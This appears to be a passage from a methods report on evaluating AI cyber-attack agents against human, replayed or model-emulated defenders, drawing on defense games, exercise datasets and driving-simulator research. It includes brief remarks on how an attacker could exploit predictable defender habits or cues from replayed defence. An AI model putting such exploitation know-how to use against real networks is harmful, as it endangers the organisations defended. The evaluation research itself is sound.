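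Giving every team the same tools removes differences in equipment, but it prevents analysts from using the scripts they wrote for their own networks. A team may also lose because it doesn't know the software.

Fixed authority might mean that defenders can isolate a machine but never shut down a service. Results then don't depend on how quickly a manager approves a request, but the test omits a part of real incident response, which is getting approval or acting without it. The rule can also give the attacker a safe place to operate. If defenders may not take the mail server offline, an attacker whose developers know this can target it first.

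A shared alert feed gives all defenders the same detection rules and display, which removes differences in how teams tune their sensors. Defenders won't see identical alerts for long, because each attack changes once a defender responds to it. If the feed is their only source of information, they can't hunt for an intruder that has raised no alert.

Testers can restrict decisions to set times in two ways. They can make attacker and defender take turns, which removes differences in speed among defenders but also among attackers. The fast attacker in the earlier containment example would lose its whole advantage. Testers can instead let the attack continue and allow defenders to act only every 15 minutes. An alert at a random moment then waits 7.5 minutes on average, which in effect adds a scripted delay.

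A cap on interventions, such as three isolations per match, stops a nervous team from cutting off half the network. But it also prevents a team that has found an intruder on ten machines from isolating all of them. Testers can instead deduct points for disruptive actions. The simulator behind the CAGE challenges does this every time the defender restores a machine, according to *Beyond CAGE* (2022). Deductions let the defender decide when to intervene, but the tester has to decide how many points to deduct for an outage.

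### The Interactive Defense Game

*Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (Prebot, Du and Gonzalez, 2023) applied most of these limits at once. Its Interactive Defense Game runs in a web browser and puts a person in the role that automated defenders had in the CAGE challenges. The player protects a fictional manufacturer's network of seven machines, the most important of which is an operational server.

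At each step the player chooses one of four actions. Monitor checks the whole network, and Analyze examines one machine. *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024), which compares the same players with a cognitive model, explains that Remove deletes malicious software from a machine, while Restore recovers the machine from a backup. The player loses points for every machine on which the attacker has administrator access. A game lasts 25 steps with no time limit.

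Prebot and colleagues recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Only 12 had both a relevant master's degree and more than five years' experience in network operations and security. Each person faced one of the two CAGE attack scripts, assigned at random, either the direct Beeline (B-line) or the slower Meander. After a quiz, a video and two practice games, each person played seven games against that attacker, always from the same starting state.

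| Average per game | Beeline | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 56.1 | 34.8 |
| Points lost by a completely passive defender | 160 | 100 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Steps to recover the server | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Players lost more against Beeline, but in both groups they lost about 35% of what a passive defender would have lost. Beeline's higher score may therefore mostly reflect how much damage it does when nobody resists, which is another reason to run an undefended baseline.

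Players facing Beeline lost fewer points and suffered fewer disruptions as they played more games, while those facing Meander did not reliably improve. Prebot and colleagues think Beeline was easier to learn because its short, consistent route let players anticipate and block the next move. They also acknowledge that Beeline left more room for improvement, since players did worse against it at first and only caught up with the Meander group.

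The same person defends differently in the seventh game than in the first, even when the menu, network and attacker are all fixed.

In this game, players with more cybersecurity background used Analyze slightly more often and tended to lose slightly more points. The correlations are weak (0.23 and 0.27 in size), but they suggest that the skills a SOC hires for were of little use with this menu. Results from such a game may therefore be a poor guide to how professional defenders perform.

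### Predictable and adaptive attackers

Neither Beeline nor Meander changes its strategy in response to the defender. The game therefore shows that people can learn to stop a predictable attacker, but not how they would do against one that also learns. *A Cyber-War Between Bots* (Du, Prebot and colleagues, 2023) found that human-like attackers were harder to defend against than deterministic ones, but the defenders in that study were simulated too.

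In *Security under Uncertainty*, Moisan and Gonzalez (2017) made a similar comparison with 927 people and far fewer actions to choose from. In each of 100 rounds, the defender either monitored the network or did nothing, and the attacker either attacked or did nothing. The players saw only an "opponent" and options A and B, so they didn't know the game was about security. One attacker chose at random. Another estimated the player's next move from their past choices and picked the best reply.

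Players began with 200 points. When they knew all the payoffs, they finished with 159 against the random attacker and 163 against the adaptive one, which is about the same. When they didn't know how likely monitoring was to stop an attack, their average against the adaptive attacker fell to 107, but their score against the random one didn't change significantly. Real defenders rarely know these odds, so the second condition is more realistic. The results also show that what testers tell defenders can change which attacker looks harder to stop.

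But the adaptive attacker followed a predictable rule. A player who exploited it perfectly could have expected to finish with 395.5 points, compared with 250 against the random attacker, though the players missed most of this opportunity. Defenders might not have the same opportunity against an AI attacker that doesn't follow one simple rule.

Players also behaved more alike against the adaptive attacker. They chose to monitor in 67% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between players. Against the random attacker, the average was 82% and the standard deviation was 19 points. Variation between defenders therefore depends on the attacker as well as the menu, so a pilot against a scripted attacker could give a poor estimate of how many defenders a test of an AI attacker needs.

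In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 people defend a simulated cloud network for 40 rounds against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning as it played. Their only decision was which of six nodes to protect. After a success, players chose the same node again 36% of the time in one version of the game and 27% in the other. After a failure, they did so 13% and 8% of the time. Random choice would repeat a node 17% of the time. The automated defenders in the study showed no such pattern.

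An attacker could exploit this habit by following a successful attack with a strike on the node the defender had just been protecting. At the players' average rates, this would work 87% to 92% of the time, compared with 83% against a defender who chose at random.

The strict limits in this game make matches easy to compare but leave little room for scores to differ, so the scores are a poor measure of how well people defended. At most one node can fall in each round, so the share of data that stays protected is always high. The players averaged 0.859 in one version and 0.853 in the other, while a defender choosing at random against an attacker choosing at random would average about 0.861. The overall average also combines results against two very different opponents, because the attacker made about 66% of its moves at random in the first ten rounds but only 8% in the last ten.

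### Branching from a saved moment

Even under strict limits, two matches soon diverge. Everyone in the Interactive Defense Game started from the same state, but by step 10 one player might be recovering a server that another had never lost. A tester can save the range partway through an attack and have several defenders continue from that point, each in a separate copy.

Suppose a tester saves one moment from each of four runs, and five defenders take over at each, producing 20 branches. The table gives invented results for how many of the 20 machines the attacker controls four hours later.

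| Saved moment | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 | Defender 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First odd login | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Stolen server password | 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Second server taken | 6 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Administrator account taken | 10 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 17 | 13 |
| Mean | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 8 |

Each result can be written as

yᵢⱼ = μ + mᵢ + dⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

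where μ is the overall mean of 8, mᵢ is the effect of moment i, dⱼ is the effect of defender j, and eᵢⱼ is whatever remains. Taking over at the first odd login lowers the attacker's total by 4 machines, for example, and having defender 5 in charge raises it by 3. The squared deviations from the overall mean add up to 320, of which the moments account for 230 (72%), the defenders for 80 (25%) and the remainder for 10 (3%).

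Defender 1 did best from every starting point. But if defender 1 had started only after the attacker took an administrator account, and defender 5 had started at the first odd login, defender 5 would have looked stronger, losing 7 machines while defender 1 lost 10.

The 72% partly reflects which moments the tester chose, since four similar moments would have explained much less. The remainder includes both chance and differences in what each defender is good at, such as spotting an intruder early or recovering from a major breach. Having each defender repeat each moment would not cleanly separate the two, because people remember what happened. In a real test, the remainder would probably be much larger than 3%.

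The moments at which a defender takes over should come from different runs, because someone who has seen hour six of an attack knows too much to take over at hour two of the same attack. The order should vary between defenders so that practice doesn't favour the later moments. Every defender also needs the same notes on what has happened so far. Starting from notes makes each branch resemble the start of a shift, so the results apply better to a team that inherits an incident than to one that has followed the intruder from the beginning.

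Saving the network is easy in a simulator, where the whole network is data in one program, but harder in a range built from real operating systems. The tester has to copy memory as well as disks, because open sessions and some of the attacker's programs exist only in memory. All the machines also have to be frozen at the same instant, or one may have a record of a connection that another hasn't opened yet. When the copies restart, clocks may jump, connections may time out and login tickets may have expired. The copy also leaves out any state held in a vendor's cloud service, as with Microsoft Defender.

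The attacker's state is also hard to save. Copying the text in a model's context is simple, but an agent may also have notes, programs running in the background and other agents working in parallel. Some developers keep part of a model's reasoning on their own servers. If the tester saves the context a few seconds after the network, the agent may remember stealing a password from a machine it hasn't yet reached in the saved network. The safest time to save is between commands, with every agent paused.

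Even a perfect copy of the attacker may issue a different next command in each branch, because the model samples its output. Some of the apparent difference between defenders will then come from this randomness. The tester can estimate the size of this effect by continuing several branches from each moment with no defender, which takes no analysts' time.

### Are bounded defenders just slow scripts?

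A critic might say that human defenders who choose from four buttons at set times do what a script could do, but more slowly and at greater expense, so the tester should write a script instead.

The Interactive Defense Game provides some evidence against this. Players could take three actions on any of seven machines and one on the whole network, which gave them 22 possible moves at each step. Everyone who played against Beeline started from the same state and faced the same strategy, yet the standard deviation of the points lost was 50.7, almost as large as the average loss. Players who spent more steps on Monitor and Analyze tended to lose more points (a correlation of 0.45), so some of the spread seems to reflect how people chose to play. Prebot and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.66, between preventive moves and smaller losses, but this is less informative, since they classified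 some moves as preventive because they had worked. A single script could not reproduce this variety, though a collection of scripts might.

The habit that Aref and colleagues found is weaker evidence. It distinguishes people from the automated defenders in that study, but a programmer could easily write a script that stays after a success and moves after a failure. Aref and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish such a rule from an explanation based on how people weigh losses and gains.

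Bounded defenders therefore still use judgement to choose moves from the menu, but they can't invent new ones. A tester can check how much this matters by randomly assigning some teams to use the menu and others to play freely, on the same range and against the same attacker. The tester writes down beforehand what counts as a menu action. Afterwards, two people who don't know who won count the actions in the free teams' logs that aren't on the menu.

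It is better to count both the actions missing from the menu and the teams that took them. Suppose 20 free teams take 2,000 actions, and 60 of these, or 3%, are missing from the menu. If 14 of the teams took at least one of those 60 actions, the menu would have changed the defence in most matches, even though it left out few actions. A single action, such as a phone call to an employee, could decide a match, so the tester should also note whether each of these actions came before the outcome was settled.

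This count can be useful even when the match results are unclear. If the attacker beats 13 of 20 bounded teams and 8 of 20 free teams, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the tester could still see from the logs what the bounded teams were unable to do. The tester can then add the most common missing actions to the menu. If none of the 20 free teams goes outside the menu, the true share of teams that would do so could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

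The range also has to make the missing actions possible. Free defenders can't phone an employee on a range without employees, so a low count of those actions on such a range might only mean that the range limited the free teams too.

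## Replaying recorded human defence

Free play by skilled defenders can cost thousands of dollars a match, and no team plays the same match twice. Open-loop replay seems to solve both problems. A tester records a good defence once, then repeats the same human decisions at the same times against every later AI attacker, at almost no cost.

### What the recording must contain

Software can repeat an action only if the recording describes it exactly. Commands typed into a terminal are easy to capture. But SOC analysts do much of their work by clicking in a web console, and a click on "Isolate" can't be replayed unless the recording also includes the name of the selected machine.

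The tester also needs to know what the defenders saw, to judge later whether an action still makes sense. This includes the alerts on screen, search results, and the messages and calls between team members. A search changes nothing on the network, but it shows what the analyst suspected. The recorded timing should include quiet periods, because a team that leaves an alert for 20 minutes may be watching the intruder or may be away from their desks. Notes written at each important decision, as suggested for free play, can supply the reasons. Finally, the tester needs a copy of the range as it was at the start.

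Public datasets from exercises record only part of the human defence. *Traffic and log data captured during a cyber defense exercise* (Tovarňák, Špaček and Vykopal, 2020) presents data from Cyber Czech, a two-day exercise with attackers, defenders and fictitious users. The data consist of network traffic flows, event logs from Linux and Windows machines, and a description of the network's layout. Such logs might show that someone disabled an account at 14:10, but not what the analyst was looking at or which other responses the team rejected.

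The 2009 Cyber Defense Exercise pitted eight US military colleges against about 30 attackers from the National Security Agency for four days. In *Toward Instrumenting Network Warfare Competitions to Generate Labeled Datasets*, Sangster, O'Connor and colleagues describe recording traffic on the attackers' connection, at the edge of the US Military Academy's network and inside that network. The sensor inside the network saw the same traffic as the academy's intrusion detection system, so a tester could work out roughly which alerts the system raised, but not which ones anyone read. *CDX CTF 2009*, a catalogue entry for the dataset, also lists intrusion alerts, web server logs and logs from the search tool Splunk.

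The academy's team suffered no major compromise, so its recording can't show much about how people respond to losing an important server. The slides for the paper, *Towards Instrumenting Network Warfare Competitions to Generate Labeled Datasets*, mention the exercise's virtual machines only as something the academy might provide later. Without them, a tester would have to rebuild the network before replaying anything on it.

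The 2009 data has these gaps because researchers collected it to test intrusion detection. Filling them would require the defenders' consent as well as better software. Sangster and colleagues warn that some participants accept sensors on the network but refuse them on their own workstations, where the clicks, searches and alerts appear. Trainees may be more willing to be recorded. Ošlejšek, Macák and Dočkalová Burská (2023), in *Dataset*, released logs of individual trainees' actions in hands-on exercises, but the trainees were following prepared scenarios with an expected course of action.

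### Isolating the wrong machine

Suppose a tester has a complete recording of a successful defence, in which the attacker broke into host A and the defending team found it there and removed it. A new attacker on an identical range breaks into host B instead. The table shows what happens when the tester replays the recorded defence against the new attacker.

| Minute | Recorded action | Why the team did it | What it does in the new run |
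|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Search all machines for a suspicious program | The program had raised an alert on host A | Nothing, because nobody reads the results |
| 40 | Isolate host A | The attacker was there | Cuts off a healthy machine |
| 55 | Reset the password of host A's user | The attacker had stolen it | Nothing, because the new attacker has a different password |
| 90 | Reimage host A and reconnect it | To remove the attacker's software | Wipes a clean machine |

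Meanwhile, the attacker on host B may be setting off alerts that get no response. If the attacker reaches its goal, the tester could report that it beat a competent human team, although a competent team would have responded to those alerts.

Replaying a team's inaction also distorts the test, and this is easier to miss. If the first attacker raised no alerts for 25 minutes, the recorded team did nothing for 25 minutes. When a new attacker raises a serious alert at minute 5, the replayed defence does nothing for the next 20 minutes, and the log contains no odd command that would help the tester notice the problem.

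Replay can also make the defender look too good. An attacker that gets onto host A unnoticed at minute 38 loses it two minutes later because the recorded team cut off access to that host at that point, so the team seems to have anticipated the attack.

An attacker that follows the recorded route exactly can still spoil the replay by moving at a different speed. At twice the recorded speed, it may have left host A for a file server well before minute 40. This is a serious problem if the recording comes from an exercise with a human red team, because an automated attacker can be far faster, as Yamin and Katt's scripted attacker was. Speeding up the recording to match would make the defenders read and think faster than people can.

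Some recorded commands may not work correctly when replayed. A command to end process 4312 fails if no process has that number, and ends the wrong program if a different one has it.

### The arithmetic of divergence

A replay diverges when the new run no longer matches the situation in which the recorded defender acted. If each recorded action still fits with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that a run has not diverged after n actions is qⁿ. With q = 0.95, this chance first drops below 50% after 14 actions.

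| Chance that each action fits | Actions until fewer than half of runs are on course | Runs on course after 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 61% |
| 95% | 14 | 8% |
| 90% | 7 | 0.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 0.001% |

Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic. Suppose that half of all runs follow the recording perfectly and that actions fit 90% of the time in the other half. The average at the start is again 95%, but 61% of runs still follow the recording after 14 actions.

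The probability also depends on the kind of action. Resetting every administrator password makes sense against many more attacks than isolating one particular machine does, so a recording full of broad measures should stay usable for longer. A tester can estimate q by showing an analyst the state of the new run before each recorded action and asking whether the action still makes sense. The analyst shouldn't know who won.

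### Reweighting old logs

A tester with many recordings could in principle estimate a new attacker's success rate without replaying the defence or running the attacker. The tester would give more weight to recordings in which the earlier attacker made choices that the new one would also make. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

The first section wrote the probability of a run as a product of the attacker's, the defender's and the network's factors. If only the attacker changes, from α to β, the other factors cancel, and the weight of a recording is

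w = ∏ₜ β(xₜ) / α(xₜ),

where xₜ is the recorded attacker's action at step t, and both probabilities are conditional on what that attacker had seen by then. The estimate is the average of w over all the recordings, counting only those in which the attacker won. It needs no model of the human defenders, which is the method's great attraction.

However, it does need α, and nobody knows how likely a human red team was to choose each command. A tester could log these probabilities if the recorded attacker was an AI system.

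Long recordings are a harder problem. The simplest version of the method keeps only the recordings that the new attacker would have matched at every step. If the attacker has a 30% chance of picking the recorded action at each step, it matches a 10-step recording with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. The tester would need roughly 170,000 such recordings to expect one match.

Weighting makes some use of the other logs, but a few of them soon dominate the average. Suppose each step offers two options, and the old attacker picks each half the time while the new one picks the first 80% of the time. Every step multiplies a log's weight by 1.6 or 0.4, and the mean squared weight grows by a factor of 1.36. By the usual approximation, a thousand 10-step logs are equivalent to only about 46 runs of the new attacker. At 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones, nearly 19,000 logs are equivalent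 to one run.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon". It proposes weighting each situation by how often the two attackers would reach it, instead of multiplying over a whole run. But the tester then has to estimate those frequencies, which is difficult when the network has a vast number of possible states and there are perhaps a dozen recorded matches. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, proved that in runs of limited length, two popular refinements of the basic method don't always give a less variable estimate, and worked out conditions under which they do.

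### Recorded traffic in driving simulators

The best measurements of how replay affects a test come from research on self-driving cars. Researchers record real traffic and replay it around a simulated car driven by a planner, the software that chooses the car's path. The planner corresponds to the AI attacker and the surrounding traffic to the defenders.

*NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a benchmark built from real driving, defines three kinds of test:

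- **Open-loop:** the planner proposes a path but doesn't control the car, and the score depends on measures such as how closely it mimics the human driver.
- **Non-reactive closed-loop:** the planner controls the car, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements.
- **Reactive closed-loop:** the planner controls the car and the other vehicles respond to it.

"Open-loop" is used differently for cyber defence and for driving tests. Open-loop replay of a cyber defence corresponds to the non-reactive closed-loop driving test, because the attacker is free to act and only its opponents follow a recording. An open-loop driving test is more like asking an AI attacker what it would do next at each step of an old log, and counting how often its answer matches the recorded attacker's action.

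*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) ran one driving planner in both replayed and reactive traffic. Other vehicles hit the planner's car from behind 60 times in replay and twice in reactive traffic. Some of the collisions in replay happened only because the car drove slightly slower than in the recording and the vehicle behind didn't brake.

Replay also hid a real fault in the planner, which was too passive in 32 cases in replayed traffic and 124 in reactive traffic. Bergamini and colleagues found that the planner would not set off at an intersection until the vehicles around it moved. In replay those vehicles always moved as recorded, which prompted the planner to go. The reactive vehicles also waited for others to move, which may have inflated the figure of 124.

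Recorded defenders could give an AI attacker similar cues. If they rush to protect a server that the new attacker hasn't noticed, they reveal that it is important.

Replay fails most often when the tested car clearly departs from the recording. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built 2,636 scenarios in which the tested car takes a different turn, changes lane or drives at another speed. Replayed traffic collided with the car in 83% of them. Zhang and colleagues chose scenarios that would force other drivers to react, so this isn't the failure rate in ordinary tests. But an AI attacker that picks its own route through a network may well depart from the recording as clearly as these cars did.

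Agreement with a recorded human predicts performance even less well. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that planners trained on human driving excel in nuPlan's open-loop test but struggle in closed-loop driving, where they control the car. Dauner and colleagues found in 2023 that the usual measures of distance from the human driver's path did not predict closed-loop performance. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with seven newer systems in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. UniAD came closest to the human path but had the second-worst driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, which is not statistically significant, but the seven pairs of figures it lists give about −0.14.

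The same study found more favourable results for short replays. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a benchmark that replays only a few seconds of traffic and scores driving systems on collisions, staying on the road and progress, rather than on similarity to the human driver. Across eight systems, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between these scores and scores in a full closed-loop simulation. The sample is small, and the system ranked third in the short replays ranked fifth in the simulation. Even so, the result suggests that a tester could replay one or two defender actions, stop before the run diverges from the recording, and score what the attacker achieved.

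*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest parallel to a recorded defender. One of the driving planners it tested simply replayed a human driver's recorded drive, whatever the other vehicles did. This drive scored 94 out of 100 when the other vehicles imitated real drivers, but only 76 when they followed a simple rule for keeping their distance. The human's decisions were the same in both tests, so the 18-point drop came from the change in the other vehicles' behaviour.

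Replacing replay with reactive opponents doesn't fully solve the problem, because scores then depend on how the opponents react. On nuPlan-R's hard scenarios, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed outscored the learned planner PlanTF by 75 to 60 in rule-following traffic, but PlanTF won by 73 to 67 in more human-like traffic. Researchers agree that the choice of traffic matters, but they agree less about its effect. Most of the learned planners in Peng's study improved in the more human-like traffic, whereas *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 planners with a different model of human-like traffic and found that nearly all the scores fell.

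Driving tests are also much shorter than intrusions. A ReactSim-Bench scenario simulates eight seconds of driving and a nuPlan run lasts 15 seconds, while an attack can take hours. An attack also offers many more choices at each step, so a recorded defence should fit the events of a new test less well than recorded driving does. However, a wrong move on the road can cause an immediate crash, while isolating the wrong laptop may do no harm.

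### Three repairs

A tester can replay the recording until the run diverges from it, then hand over to another defender, such as a person, a script or a model trained on recordings. To detect divergence, the tester should compare what the defender would see now with what the recorded defender saw. Checking only whether the next recorded action still makes sense will miss cases where the present attacker is setting off alerts during a period in which the recorded defender did nothing.

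The substitute may then do most of the defending. If each recorded action has a 95% chance of fitting, a 50-action recording supplies about 18 actions on average before the handover. Such a result mainly reflects the substitute's performance, so the tester should report when each handover took place. A person who takes over also needs notes on the attack so far, as do defenders who continue from a saved moment. A substitute model may perform worst just when it takes over. In ReactSim-Bench, the best traffic model caused 0.01 collisions per scenario when it controlled every vehicle, but 0.14 when the tested car left the recorded path.

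The tester can instead tie the recorded actions to conditions. "Isolate host A at minute 40" becomes "isolate the machine that raised the alert, 15 minutes after the alert". This rule also covers an attack on host B, but whoever writes it has to guess why the team isolated host A. It may have been because of the alert, because it was the second alert that hour, or because the machine's owner phoned to complain. A rule based on any of these reasons would fit the recording, but each would produce a different defence against a new attacker. With several recordings, the tester can write the rules from some and check them against the others. The result is a response playbook with human timing, which an attacker can learn to exploit like any other script.

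The third repair uses a library of recordings. At each decision, the range finds the recorded moment most similar to the present one and does what that defender did next. Whole histories rarely match. If the attacker has a 30% chance of matching each log at each step, the library needs about 26 logs for an even chance of a match after three steps, 285 after five and over 117,000 after ten. The tester therefore has to compare summaries, such as which machines the attacker holds and which alerts are open. This makes matches far more common, but the replayed defender may switch between recordings of teams with different plans. It might leave an infected server online because one team was watching the intruder there, then switch to a recording of a team that never knew about the server.

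Peng and colleagues avoid some of this by simulating reactions only for the vehicles that interact most with the tested car, while the rest repeat the recording. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) likewise reports its most robust results with half the traffic reactive and half replayed, though fewer collisions don't prove that the simulation was more realistic. On a cyber range, the people who respond to the attack would have to be live or simulated, but the rest of the company's activity could be replayed from a recording.

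### Where plain replay still works

Replay is reliable when nothing in the recording needs to respond to the attacker, which is mostly true of background activity. Recorded logins, software updates and helpdesk work could give the attacker activity to hide in on a range like Zero Energy, which had no real users.

The replayed activity has to look like the live activity around it. Sangster and colleagues recall that in a well-known set of test data from the 1990s, every malicious packet had one of two values in a field that limits how far a packet can travel, so a trivial detector could find the attacks by checking that field. Old timestamps or unusual addresses could help a defender pick out a live attacker, or help the attacker work out which users aren't real. The attacker could also notice the replay if they shut down the mail server and the recorded staff carried on sending email.

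A tester can also use recordings to compare detection tools, which was the intended use of the 2009 captures. The tester feeds the same traffic and logs to two tools and sees which detects more of the attack. Neither tool has to stop it. The results apply only to the recorded attack, so measuring how detectable an AI attacker is requires a recording of that attacker.

A tester could show such a recording to people as well as tools. For example, the tester could record one undefended run of an AI attacker and play the alerts and logs in real time to 20 SOC teams. Each team would investigate as it normally does and note the first action it would take that affects the attacker, and when. All the teams would face exactly the same attack, which free play can't offer, and nothing a team did before that action could have changed the attack. The test would measure how quickly people notice the attack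 and decide to act. The tester would still need a live run to find out whether the action would have stopped the attacker.

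## Models trained to act like human defenders

An emulated defender is a model built to act as a human defender would in the same situation. Unlike a recording of human defenders, it might respond when an attacker takes a new route. If the intruder appeared on host B instead of host A, a good emulation would isolate host B. It could also play thousands of matches cheaply and give every AI attacker the same opponent.

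A model that emulates a human defender should reproduce the person's mistakes too. If it emulates an overworked analyst, it should miss the alerts that the analyst would miss. Language-model defenders built to stop attacks, like the one in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' tests, have a different purpose. Researchers have taken three approaches to emulation: models based on a theory of human memory, models that imitate logged decisions, and language models that do an analyst's job.

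### Choosing from remembered cases

Instance-based learning (IBL) is a theory of how people make decisions from experience. Cleotilde Gonzalez of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues have used it to model attackers and defenders. *SpeedyIBL* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2021) gives the equations for the current version of the theory.

An IBL model stores each experience as an instance, made up of a situation, an action and its outcome. The activation of instance i at time t measures how easily the model recalls it:

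Λᵢ = ln ∑ (t − t′)⁻ᵈ + α ∑ⱼ Simⱼ + σ ln((1 − ξ) / ξ)

The first sum covers every earlier time t′ at which the model had this experience, so frequent and recent experiences are easier to recall. The decay d sets how fast memories fade. The middle term compares each feature j of the present situation with the same feature of the remembered one. The last term adds noise of size σ, using a random number ξ between 0 and 1.

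Activation determines the probability of recalling the instance, and these probabilities determine the blended value V of an action:

Pᵢ = e^(Λᵢ/τ) / ∑ₖ e^(Λₖ/τ)

V = ∑ᵢ Pᵢ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the remembered outcome, the sums run over all instances of that action, and τ is usually σ√2. The model takes the action with the highest blended value.

Suppose the model has ignored one kind of alert four times. It lost nothing at steps 2, 4 and 6, but lost 10 points at step 9. Restoring the machine always loses 1 point. With d = 0.5, σ = 0.25, equally similar situations and the random term set to zero, the model at step 10 has a 34% probability of recalling the loss. This gives ignoring the alert a value of −3.4, so the model restores the machine. If the same alert next appears at step 20, the probability falls to 7% and the value of ignoring it rises to −0.7, so the model ignores it. A plain average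 of the four experiences would give −2.5 both times. The model behaves like someone who is alarmed by a recent incident and later becomes complacent.

Du and colleagues built an IBL defender for the network in the Interactive Defense Game. It received the activity and compromise status of every machine, much as a player would, and learned from its own games rather than from the human players' decisions. They ran 40 simulated defenders through 2,000 games against each attacker and compared them with the 120 human players. Both the model and the players lost more points to Beeline than to Meander and improved more against Beeline, but the players learned more efficiently.

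This is weak evidence that the model resembles people, because a passive defender also loses more against Beeline, and almost any learner has more room to improve against it. Du and colleagues compared only average losses and left predicting individual decisions to later work. Each person played only seven games, so there is no human data to compare with nearly all of the model's 2,000-game learning curve.

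Earlier models had even less support. *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense* (2017) describes an IBL model of an analyst using a simplified intrusion detection system. The model predicted that the analyst's accuracy would depend on their past experience of threats and their tolerance of them. According to Du and colleagues, nobody had evaluated the early models of this kind against human defenders.

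The evidence for attackers is somewhat better. *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Gonzalez, 2020) reports that people playing an insider attacker attacked far more often than perfectly rational players would, and that an IBL model accurately predicted this bias. The survey *Modeling Human Behavior Part II* (2022) describes an IBL attacker that played four rounds of 25 trials and preferred the same targets as human players. In these games, the model matched people's choices and their scores.

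But the games gave players many similar choices and quick feedback. A SOC may not learn for months, if ever, that dismissing an alert was a mistake. IBL models can assign a delayed outcome to earlier decisions, but they can't learn from an outcome that is never reported to them.

### Imitating logged decisions

Imitation learning starts from records of what people saw and did. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a model learns to predict a person's next action from what the person saw. In inverse reinforcement learning, the model first infers a goal that would explain the person's actions and then learns to pursue it.

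Training a model to act like a human defender requires records of many decisions. Freitas and Gharib (2024) released GUIDE with *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, and describe it as the largest public collection of real security incidents. It covers two weeks at 6,100 organisations. Analysts there triaged about a million incidents, grading each as a true positive, a false positive or a benign (informational) positive.

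Only 26,000 of the 1.6 million alerts in GUIDE, or 1.6%, have a label for the analysts' response after triage. The dataset has nearly 40 triage labels for every response label, so it is much better suited to emulating an analyst's verdict than the containment that may follow.

Freitas and Gharib also trained models on Microsoft's wider customer data. Their response model chose between containing an account, isolating a device and stopping a virtual machine. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.99 out of 1, where F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of real cases found. They trained and scored the model only on alerts to which analysts had responded in one of these ways, so the score doesn't measure how well it predicts whether an analyst would act at all. In the region GUIDE comes from, 86% of the responses were account containments.

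The triage results are also weaker for this purpose than they look. In the same region, the model agreed with analysts on 93% of 9,160 incidents, but it dismissed as harmless 220 of the 1,149 that analysts had graded as true positives, or 19%. Freitas and Gharib call this error rare, at 2.4%, but that figure is a share of all incidents. An emulated defender with this fault would ignore almost one in five of the attacks that real analysts recognised.

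*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) adds priority labels to GUIDE. For each of 499 organisations, experts with the full context chose the 20 incidents that analysts should look at first. A defender with a long queue needs such priorities, but a model trained on these choices would learn good practice rather than what busy teams did.

Because records of real analysts are scarce, some researchers train models to imitate simulated ones. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) trained reinforcement learning agents to classify network events, then trained an assistant to imitate which information those agents requested. In a later test, 13 people who were not SOC analysts classified events 21.1% more accurately with the assistant's help. This is evidence that the assistant is useful, but it doesn't show that the assistant behaves like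 an analyst.

In *Adversarial Inverse Learning of Defense Policies Conditioned on Human Factor Models* (2024), Ravari, Jiang and colleagues tried to capture differences between defenders in the CAGE 2 simulator with three numbers: the chance of acting in time (fatigue), the weight given to the downsides of acting (risk tolerance), and the chance that an action works (expertise). A tester could adjust these to vary the defence from a tired novice to an alert expert. But the defenders they imitated were again reinforcement learning agents. Their model of fatigue also treats each missed step as independent, whereas a tired person might miss everything for an hour.

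### Language models in the analyst's role

A language model has already learned a lot about security work, so it may need fewer examples. Developers can prompt it with instructions for the job or fine-tune it (train it further on relevant records).

*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters to write response actions from system logs. An action can be a single command or a whole procedure, so the model isn't limited to a fixed list. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) fine-tuned a similar model and scored how well it estimated the state of the network and predicted alerts. The model predicted alerts better during attacks than during normal activity, when false alarms followed no pattern. The goal of both projects is correct judgements, which aren't always the ones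 a real team would make.

*CORTEX* (2025) offers more suitable training data because its records include the alert, each query, the intermediate findings and the final verdict. Testers can score a model on the steps of an investigation as well as its conclusion. However, its stated purpose is to train agents to follow disciplined playbooks, and Schlette's interviews suggest that real teams sometimes depart from theirs.

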